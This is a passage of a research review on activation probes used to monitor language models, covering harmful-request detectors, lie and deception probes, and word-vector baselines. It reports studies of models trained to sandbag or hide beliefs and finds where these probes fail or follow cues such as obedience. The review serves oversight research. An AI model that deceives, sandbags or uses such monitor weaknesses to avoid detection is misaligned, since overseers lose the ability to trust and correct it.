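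On new questions of this kind, the researchers' chosen probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the text. Both missed 8.6% of short attack requests, so the probe didn't avoid false alarms just by flagging less. Its false alarm rate is much lower than the 40% to 80% on XSTest, though the questions and models were different. The researchers did not train the same probe without the lookalike questions, so it's unclear how much those questions helped. They recommend diverse training data but say their probes are still fragile when the kind of input changes.

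*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) allows a closer comparison with Wang and colleagues. Fomin trained probes on a large mixture of harmful and harmless collections, holding out one collection at a time for testing. The table compares the two studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B, where both used the last layer.

| Unseen collection | Trained on Alpaca and one harmful collection (Wang and colleagues) | Trained on 16 other collections (Fomin) |
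|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests detected) | 15% or 42% | 91% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests detected) | 8% or 29% | 43% |
| Dolly (harmless requests passed) | 86% or 94% | 99.6% |

The training method and number of examples also differed, but the improvement suggests that narrow training data caused much of the original failure. Fomin's probe still missed more than half of HarmBench, so narrow data was not the only cause. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test requests came from the same collections, and 0.912 on collections it had not seen. For three other models, AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 points in the same comparison.

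A mixture of collections can still contain shortcuts. A classifier using Llama's activations could identify which of the 17 collections a request came from with 89% accuracy, and 11 of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Fomin found 14 sparse autoencoder features whose usefulness depended on particular collections, but removing these features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop. Removing the directions that best identified the collections made detection slightly worse, possibly because those directions also carried information about harm.

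The models judge harmfulness well when asked, so asking might also help a probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the request and read the activations after it. On unseen datasets, this raised the probe's AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but only 0.6 for a Qwen model that was already near the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well (3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points, respectively). Most of the gain therefore came from asking the model to classify at all, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

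Word counts can also help researchers clean their training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, including innocent ones such as medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the training examples but relied too much on certain words, so the researchers used a word-counting classifier to find and discard examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. The probe's AUROC then averaged above 0.91 on six outside datasets. It still wrongly flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

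The largest of these efforts, by the company Reflection AI, used over a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. The probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). But it still scored higher on a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates below 10% (0.884 against 0.781).

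The probe flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless in conversations that also contained harmful ones, but only 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations, so it may respond partly to a conversation's general subject. Some of the flags could also be correct, because many of the flagged passages seemed harmful when the researchers read them.

On single requests from an outside benchmark, the probe's AUROC was 0.962, slightly higher than those of the three text monitors. It flagged 5.7% of the harmless requests. The text monitors did better at low false-alarm rates, which matter most when nearly all users are harmless. The harmful and harmless requests came from different parts of the benchmark, so a word-counting baseline would show how much of the 0.962 required a language model.

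### When the text gives the answer away

Even a probe that generalises well may add little to a monitor that reads the text. Developers hope that activations will reveal misbehaviour that a model doesn't write down, but tests of probes often include written evidence of it. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to underperform, and the probe might detect that instruction. The instruction is good evidence of the behaviour, unlike the phrasing of AdvBench, but a text monitor could find it too.

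*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points.

They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the AUROC dropped from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58. For sandbagging, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.51, which is practically chance. As with the model that marked its answers with a section sign, the extra training may have changed the activations as well as the text, so the filtering results are easier to interpret. The two experiments suggest that a high AUROC on sandbagging can largely reflect how openly the model discusses it. Similar doubts apply to probes for deception.

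*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) compares monitors meant to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction hidden in a file, changed a model's answer. One set of monitors uses the activations from the conversation in which the model gave that answer. Others use activations from the same model as it processes a paraphrase, the same text in another format, or the same conversation with an added system prompt.

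Across four models, monitors using the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Monitors using the same words processed in another context were at most slightly worse, at 0.95 to 0.97. With paraphrases, the AUROC was 0.87 to 0.91. Most of the information was therefore available from the text when the same model processed it again, but this doesn't show that a word counter could have found it.

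The original activations gave a consistent but small advantage of up to 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage could be larger when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. The meaning of the text is a poor guide to what the model did in those cases, so testing only those cases would show more clearly what activations add.

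## Lie detectors that follow likelihood or obedience

A lie that looks like an honest answer is hard to detect from text alone, so activations might help a great deal. Researchers usually define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. If a model's statement contradicts what its activations represent as true, a probe might detect the mismatch. But researchers need examples of lies to train such a probe, and they produced most of their examples by telling the model to lie.

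People have proposed three kinds of probes as lie detectors. *Truth probes* are trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and the same sentence with "South Africa" in place of "Russia". *Lie probes* are trained on true and false replies in a conversation, and *deception probes* on examples of models that were told, or given a reason, to mislead someone.

### Early doubts about truth probes

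In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a published truth probe for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probe was 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject it had not been trained on, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. They concluded that the probe had learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

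A lie detector may track how likely a text is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave its text. It was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the most probable country is still France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, and these probes transferred better to other subjects. A probe trained only on likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, scored below chance on some datasets where likely statements tended to be false. This is good evidence that truth probes can detect more than likelihood.

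Truth probes also pass a test that the harmful-request probes failed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the letter and word sequences of statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated Spanish translations. This classifier was 50% accurate, while the published probes reached 96% to 99%. Within two datasets that compare numbers, however, the text classifier reached 97% to 99%, so wording explains the results there.

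However, a text classifier can't rule out every cue, because some, such as obedience, depend on how a reply relates to the rest of the conversation. Marks and Tegmark explicitly left obedience out of their study. In their example, a model told to answer incorrectly replies that Paris is in Egypt, which is false but is what the user asked for.

Lie detectors can also follow the views of a character. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied methods that search for a model's knowledge without labels. They randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to film reviews, and the methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They also proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can perfectly satisfy the leading method's training objective. They expected future methods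 to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Probes trained on an instruction to deceive

The standard way to train a deception probe is to pair the same true sentence with two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive person, and the researcher inserts the sentence as the model's reply both times. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the activations, excluding those for the last five tokens so that it can't rely on the fact itself. It therefore learns to predict which instruction preceded the sentence.

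Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. With the standard instructions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, where pressure leads models to contradict facts they know. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, raised this to 0.697. They conclude that deception comes in several kinds that need different probes. This may be true, but a probe that mostly follows the wording of its training instructions would produce the same pattern, much as Noël found for evaluation awareness.

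Testing such a probe on new topics is not enough to show that it detects lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history also scored perfectly on geography and science. But the lies in all three subjects used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

A harder test is to remove the instruction to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the belief. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the prompt asked for, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained lies, where 0.50 is chance. We would expect this drop if the detectors had relied on the instruction, though the questions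 had also changed, from trivia to the models' own behaviour. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the code for a well-known deception probe set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies the probe caught, at a 1% false alarm rate, from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Newer work has the same overlap. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and then gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right, so the model is also following an instruction in every lie in those data.

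### Fifteen characters who deny facts

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of these cues so far in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would deny the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, which produced 8,916 answers in total. The prompts described the character ("You are a staunch conspiracy theorist") but didn't tell the model what to say. For example, when asked whether the Moon landing was staged, Llama said it was real when answering as the assistant, but called it a Hollywood fake when playing the conspiracy theorist.

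The researchers ran nine earlier probes on these answers (the paper counts eight, probably because two are versions of the same probe). On Llama, six of the nine had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could classify every answer correctly by recognising the prompt. The true answer was also the more likely text in 83% of the pairs.

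To remove the first of these cues, the researchers inserted the assistant's true answer after the character's prompt, as though the model had said it in character. They call this *shared-persona prefill*. Both answers now follow the same prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt to tell which is true. The change also reverses other cues, because a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is saying something unlikely and out of character. The comparison is therefore deliberately hard for a probe that relies on those cues.

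Inserting an answer that the model did not write could by itself disrupt a probe. But when both answers were placed under the assistant's prompt instead, a probe based on the question "Did you lie?" scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the characters' prompts. Insertion alone therefore does not explain the lower score, at least for that probe.

### Truth against one cue at a time

Von Klinski and colleagues then built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one cue:

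- *Likelihood.* The model sees 16 rounds of simple questions in which wrong answers earn a point and nearly all the answers given are wrong. By the last question ("Is 11 a prime number?"), the false answer is the likelier one.
- *Persona belief.* The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The true answer is 42, and the false one is Nora's.
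- *Obedience.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other prompts ask for round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't give the answer away.

The table shows each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. Each row is labeled with the probe's training data.

| Training material | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Obedience |
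|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
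| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three earlier probes left out of the table scored between 0.046 and 0.070 on obedience. So eight of the nine probes scored below chance on that test, from 0.03 to 0.39.

The ninth detector, based on "Are you being deceptive?", would score 0.044 on obedience, similar to the others, if its direction had not been reversed. Its developers reversed it because that worked better in their own experiments, but on Llama the reversed version ranked the answers backwards in two of the other tests.

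The likelihood test is probably too easy. In the published example, each question comes with a line stating the correct answer, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply agrees with that line. The perfect scores on this test may therefore not show that a probe is unaffected by likelihood.

### What a score near zero means

An AUROC near 0.5 on one of these tests is hard to interpret. The probe may read the wrong layer, or may have learned something about cities that doesn't carry over to sums. A score of 0.03 is much more informative, because a probe that ranks almost every pair of answers the wrong way round must be detecting some difference between the two groups very reliably. With 200 answers of each kind, chance alone would typically move the score only to about 0.47 or 0.53.

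The test also limits what the difference could be. Every true answer in it is disobedient and every false one is obedient, so the two labels are exact opposites, and for any probe

AUROC for obedience = 1 − AUROC for truth.

The probe that scored 0.032 as a truth detector therefore scores 0.968 as an obedience detector.

A lie detector can fail even when the activations contain the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train a Gemma-2-9B model to report a secret bit (0 or 1) correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so those conversations can't show which of the two a probe has learned. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had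 about twice as many examples, and it may only be reading a copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. Even so, the activations contained the information that the first probe failed to detect.

In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. As with the stars and moons, testing on held-out data of the same kind did not reveal the difference.

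A probe can respond to truth and still score near zero on this test. Suppose its output rises by one standard deviation of noise when an answer is true and by four when it is obedient. When the two are opposed, true answers get outputs three standard deviations lower on average than false ones, and the AUROC is about 0.02. If every answer were equally obedient, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.76. The obedience test shows that the brackets affect these probes' outputs more than the sum does. Measuring each effect separately would require all four combinations of right and wrong sums and brackets, as in Devbunova's two-by-two design for prompts.

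The test may also exaggerate the effect. Several of the probes read the last token of the reply, which here is the closing bracket that breaks the rule. A reply with the wrong bracket is presumably unlikely text as well as disobedient.

One result suggests that the training data are not the whole explanation. A probe trained on bare statements, with no instructions or conversation around them, still scored only 0.070 on obedience, although those data gave it nothing to obey and so no obedience cue to learn. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn honesty as one of the principles they must comply with, so a false statement and a broken rule may look similar in the activations. If so, the overlap is in the model, and a researcher who searched only the training data for cues would not find it.

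### Training on disobedient truths

The researchers build their own probe from the same true and false statements as the older truth probes, the negations of those statements, and questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt says "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" as one reply, labeled honest, and "No" as another, labeled deceptive. The model gives the obedient answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so in these examples the true answer is both disobedient and unlikely.

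On Llama, this probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on all three tests. As the researchers say, the perfect scores are not surprising, because they had trained the probe to ignore the cues that the tests used. The persona answers are better evidence because they are full sentences on new subjects, and the probe scored nearly the same when the true answer suited the prompt (0.978, with both answers under the assistant's prompt) as when it didn't (0.976). A probe that had only learned to prefer disobedient replies would have failed in one of these two conditions.

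It is less clear whether removing the obedience cue explains why the probe does well on the personas. When the researchers rebuilt the probe step by step from the bare-statement probe, the largest gain in the persona score came from reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the last word of the statement. That change alone raised the score under the shared persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898, while the obedience score stayed low, at 0.164. Putting the statements into a chat changed little. Adding the disobedient truths then raised the persona score from 0.885 to 0.976 and the obedience score from 0.105 to 1.000.

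The older probes show the same pattern. The one trained on replies that repeat or contradict given information had the lowest obedience score of all on Llama (0.032), yet scored 0.901 under the shared persona prompt. Across the nine older probes, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.06. Nine probes are too few to measure the correlation well, but on Llama, the bracket test is evidently a poor guide to which probes a persona will mislead.

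### A probe that passes all three tests and still fails

The obedience problem was less consistent on the Gemma models. Six of the nine earlier probes scored far below chance on Gemma 3, but only four did on Gemma 4. The probe trained on repeated or contradicted information scored slightly higher than the new probe under Gemma 3's shared persona prompts (0.934 against 0.900).

The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was perfect on the persona answers under their own prompts but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. By the reasoning above, it must be following something other than truth, yet it passed the tests for likelihood (1.000), persona belief (1.000) and obedience (0.990). Von Klinski and colleagues accept that further confounding factors probably remain.

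One possible explanation is the way the probe works. It asks the model whether its previous answer was a lie, then reads the activations at the model's "Yes" or "No". A model playing a flat-earther that has said the Earth is round might well answer, in character, that this was a lie. The Nora prompt would not reveal the problem, because it only mentions a private belief about one sum and leaves the model free to disagree. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's answers to the follow-up question would test this explanation.

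The new probe may have weaknesses too. It did worst on fictional characters. On Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books under the shared prompt. The researchers suggest that models have read so much about these fictional worlds that they entangle facts about them with facts about the real one.

Nearly everything these personas deny is common knowledge, so a probe that detected widely accepted claims would also do well, and none of the tests address this. Marks and Tegmark had already said that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their simple statements. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so their data can't show how a probe treats an honest mistake.

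### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

In all these scores, a flat-earther's answer counts as a lie when a model gives it. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer can mislead a user in the same way whatever the model's reason for giving it.

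Cooney and colleagues define lying more narrowly, so that the model must believe the opposite of what it says in the same context. They point out that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case it isn't lying. A probe that doesn't flag the flat-earther would then be correct. This definition also suits a user who asked for a story and would only be annoyed by a warning. Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play, and count this as a fault.

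The definition of a lie therefore matters a good deal for the persona results. Under the shared prompt, a score well below 0.5 could even mean that a probe correctly follows the character's beliefs, since a sincere flat-earther who gave the true answer would be lying. The definition doesn't affect the obedience test, because no reasonable definition makes "(13)" a lie and "[11]" the truth.

A truth probe that detects false statements would also miss deception that doesn't involve any. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead people in this way.

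An older detector, which doesn't use activations, asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and classifies the answers. According to *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), the detector's output correlated strongly with how likely the model was to lie next (0.84 to 0.96). It could raise an alarm when the prompt had made the model prone to lying but the model had not yet lied. A measure of the model's tendency to lie might be more useful for some purposes than a measure of whether it has lied, but the two are different.

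### Finding the part of a probe that transfers

Von Klinski and colleagues had to know a cue before they could train against it. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to avoid this requirement in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by restricting what a probe can use. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging and a false report about insider trading. The AUROC was 0.706 on the insider trading report and 0.606 on sandbagging.

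They then described the training activations by their 100 *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most. They used labelled answers from the new setting to search for the components that helped most there, but still trained the probe only on role-play. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading report with 13 components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging with 14, so the training data already contained the useful information. A probe limited to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original, so those were not the components that helped.

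A developer would not have labelled examples of a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the training texts at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast and rate how well it should generalise. The 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading report but only 25% on sandbagging, where the AUROC was still 0.662. The language model has to recognise a cue from a handful of texts, which should be feasible for a topic or a phrase but much harder for obedience or likelihood. The study covers only one model and one training set.

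Real examples of models lying on their own initiative may be very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonesty. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than equal numbers of negatives and positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

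More negative examples should make a probe less likely to rely on cues that are also common among negatives. If three lies happen to be long, a probe trained on them and three short honest replies could separate them by length, but among hundreds of honest replies, many would be long too. Extra negatives can't help if the lies share something that no honest reply has. For dishonesty, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested only on the benchmark that had supplied the training examples, so such a cue would not have lowered the scores. For spam, they also tested the email probes on text messages. With very few positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC on the text messages by just 0.012 and slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

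Generating synthetic positive examples has a similar limit. Doubling the number of spam examples with messages written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance fell, apparently because the probes were learning GPT-4o-mini's style. Similarly, if a developer caught a model lying three times and had another model write a thousand similar lies, a probe trained on them could end up detecting the second model's writing style instead of lying.

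## Maps, dates, pain and emotion in static word vectors

Most of the cues in the earlier cases came from how researchers assembled their data. Ordinary language contains cues too, because words for related things tend to appear in similar text. Articles about Australian towns share a vocabulary, and so do stories about grief. A probe could use these associations to locate a town or identify an emotion, so its success may show only that the model has learned which words go together.

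### Claims about place, time, emotion and pain

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2 models, then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. On held-out names, the probes for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain (1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0). Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that these models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

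In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. They calculated each emotion's direction by taking the model's average activation on that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions. They interpret each direction as a broad concept of the emotion and report that these directions influence the model's behavior. They call this "functional emotions" and say it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

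In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They compared activations on sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain ("The knife slices into my finger. I feel:") with those on sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events. They concluded that models represent pain separately from fear and from negative feeling in general, and that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model itself.

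### One fixed vector per word

A *static word vector* is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. An algorithm computes it once from a large corpus and it stays fixed, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a name or a story, a researcher can average the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

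Static vectors are a stronger baseline than word counts because they can connect words that never appeared in the probe's training data. They are much weaker than a language model, which processes each word in context. Anything a probe can decode from static vectors is available from word associations alone. Richer word statistics might succeed where static vectors fail, so the probe's accuracy on static vectors is only a lower bound on what word statistics can provide.

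In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same types of decoder as the original studies on three standard sets of static word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText).

| Property | Measure | Static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain or control sentence | AUROC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
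| Emotion in a story | AUROC | 0.84–0.88 | no score on the same stories |

The emotion row has no comparison because Anthropic did not release its stories. Barenholtz instead used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote under the same instructions. The static vectors assigned 41% to 51% of new stories to the right emotion, compared with 8% for guessing. It isn't clear how much better Claude's activations would have done.

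Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objected that studies of emotion circuits used texts with explicit emotion words, so the circuits might only detect those words. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning the emotion's name from their stories, but the stories still contain related words. Barenholtz showed how well those related words predict the emotion by building directions from the static vectors of the emotions' names, without any stories. These directions still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 on stories that avoided the names.

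Another of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests is harder to explain by vocabulary. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, with no other change to the prompt, made the "terrified" direction more active, but only in the later layers. The larger number is alarming only in combination with the drug. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't test this kind of result.

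The static vectors did not match the language models on a few of the pain results. They distinguished pain from intense positive experiences only weakly (0.66 to 0.71), whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that the directions in all 25 models separated the two. However, the static vectors reproduced much of the evidence that pain is distinct from fear. In the language models, the cosine similarity between the pain and fear directions averaged only 0.12, partly because the fear sentences were among the controls that the researchers subtracted to obtain the pain direction. When they built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. The same change in the static vectors raised it from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61.

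In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar baseline and obtained almost the same separation of pain from controls. They then tested conversations, where the language models' pain direction was 1.03 standard deviations more active when a user attacked the model than when the user was suffering. In four sets of static vectors, this difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. In at least 22 of the 25 models, the direction was also less active when users aimed the same insults at themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot").

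They conclude that correlations between words can't explain this result, but the evidence supports only the claim that averages of fixed word vectors can't. Such an average carries little information about who is insulting whom, so the models must be using context, though a model could track the target of an insult without being in pain.

### Countries, centuries and continents

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that their probe could produce a map even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe itself could learn each country's average coordinates from its training data. Barenholtz calculated that predicting each place's coordinates from the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96, which is higher than any of the language models reached. A high R² is therefore not evidence that a model represents location in more detail than the country.

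To test for detail within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. The correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. For years of death within a century, it was 0.12 and 0.05. Barenholtz concludes that the language model does better mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

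Some of these correlations would be low even for a model with a real map or timeline. Suppose that a probe reads a blurred map whose errors are as large within countries as between them. If its overall accuracy is R², and a share *s* of the variation lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

*r* = √( R²*s* / (R²*s* + 1 − R²) ).

Only 0.4% of the variation in years of death lies within centuries, and about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries.

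| | R² | Expected from a blurred map or timeline | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death, GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Year of death, Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Latitude, GloVe | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Latitude, Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

For years of death, the observed correlations are almost exactly what a blurred timeline would produce, so the century test is not evidence against a blurred timeline. For latitude, the correlations are lower than a blurred map would produce, which supports Barenholtz's view that sorting by country accounts for some of the accuracy.

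Llama-2 contains more detail about places than its ordinary probe uses. Barenholtz regressed country out of the activations and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also regressing out what static vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this detail was not in the static vectors, at least not in a linear form. The detail could still come from information about smaller regions rather than a continuous map. Gurnee and Tegmark note that about a quarter of their place names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

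Another test is to leave whole regions out of the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Leaving out the country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16 for their largest model, where 0.5 is chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence for a map and accepted that a hierarchy of regions could also produce it.

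When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, predictions for those continents were worse than guessing the average (R² below zero) for every representation, both static vectors and language models. This counts against a linear latitude and longitude scale that a probe could extend to unseen continents. It doesn't rule out a curved map, since a linear probe fitted to one part of a curve can be badly wrong elsewhere.

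With years of death, the probes failed mainly when they had to extrapolate. When three middle periods were each left out of training, with data remaining on both sides, Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 to 133 years, similar to the 101 years when nothing was left out. When the earliest and latest periods were left out, the error was 509 and 337 years, respectively.

### Vectors for identified people and places

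Averaged word vectors don't distinguish between people or places that share a name, a disadvantage unrelated to maps. The vectors for "John" and "Adams" mix everyone with those names. Barenholtz therefore also tested static vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. The table compares results for the places and people that have an article vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model trained on less text than Llama-2.

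| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Vector of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

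The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death, as measured by R². Much of what a language model adds to the words of a name may therefore be identifying who or what the name refers to. The match on coordinates is less impressive in kilometres, where Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors. R² penalises large errors heavily, so Pythia probably makes a few very bad guesses that lower its R² despite its greater precision elsewhere.

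The comparison also favours the article vectors because each one is already matched to the right person or place, while a language model has to identify the person or place from the name. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which was also a source for the place data. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair competitor to the language models.

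### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Can a probe decode the property from the model's activations? It can for place, time, emotion and pain.
- Are word associations enough to decode it? They are enough for a large part of the accuracy in all four cases, but not for all of it.
- Does the model use it? Static vectors can't help with this question, because they don't produce any behaviour that could depend on the property.

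The evidence on whether models use this information comes from interventions, which vary a good deal in strength. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the name of a work and the words "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade in all three examples they show. The model evidently uses the neuron to predict dates, but three examples are little evidence that it uses the wider timeline that the probes decode.

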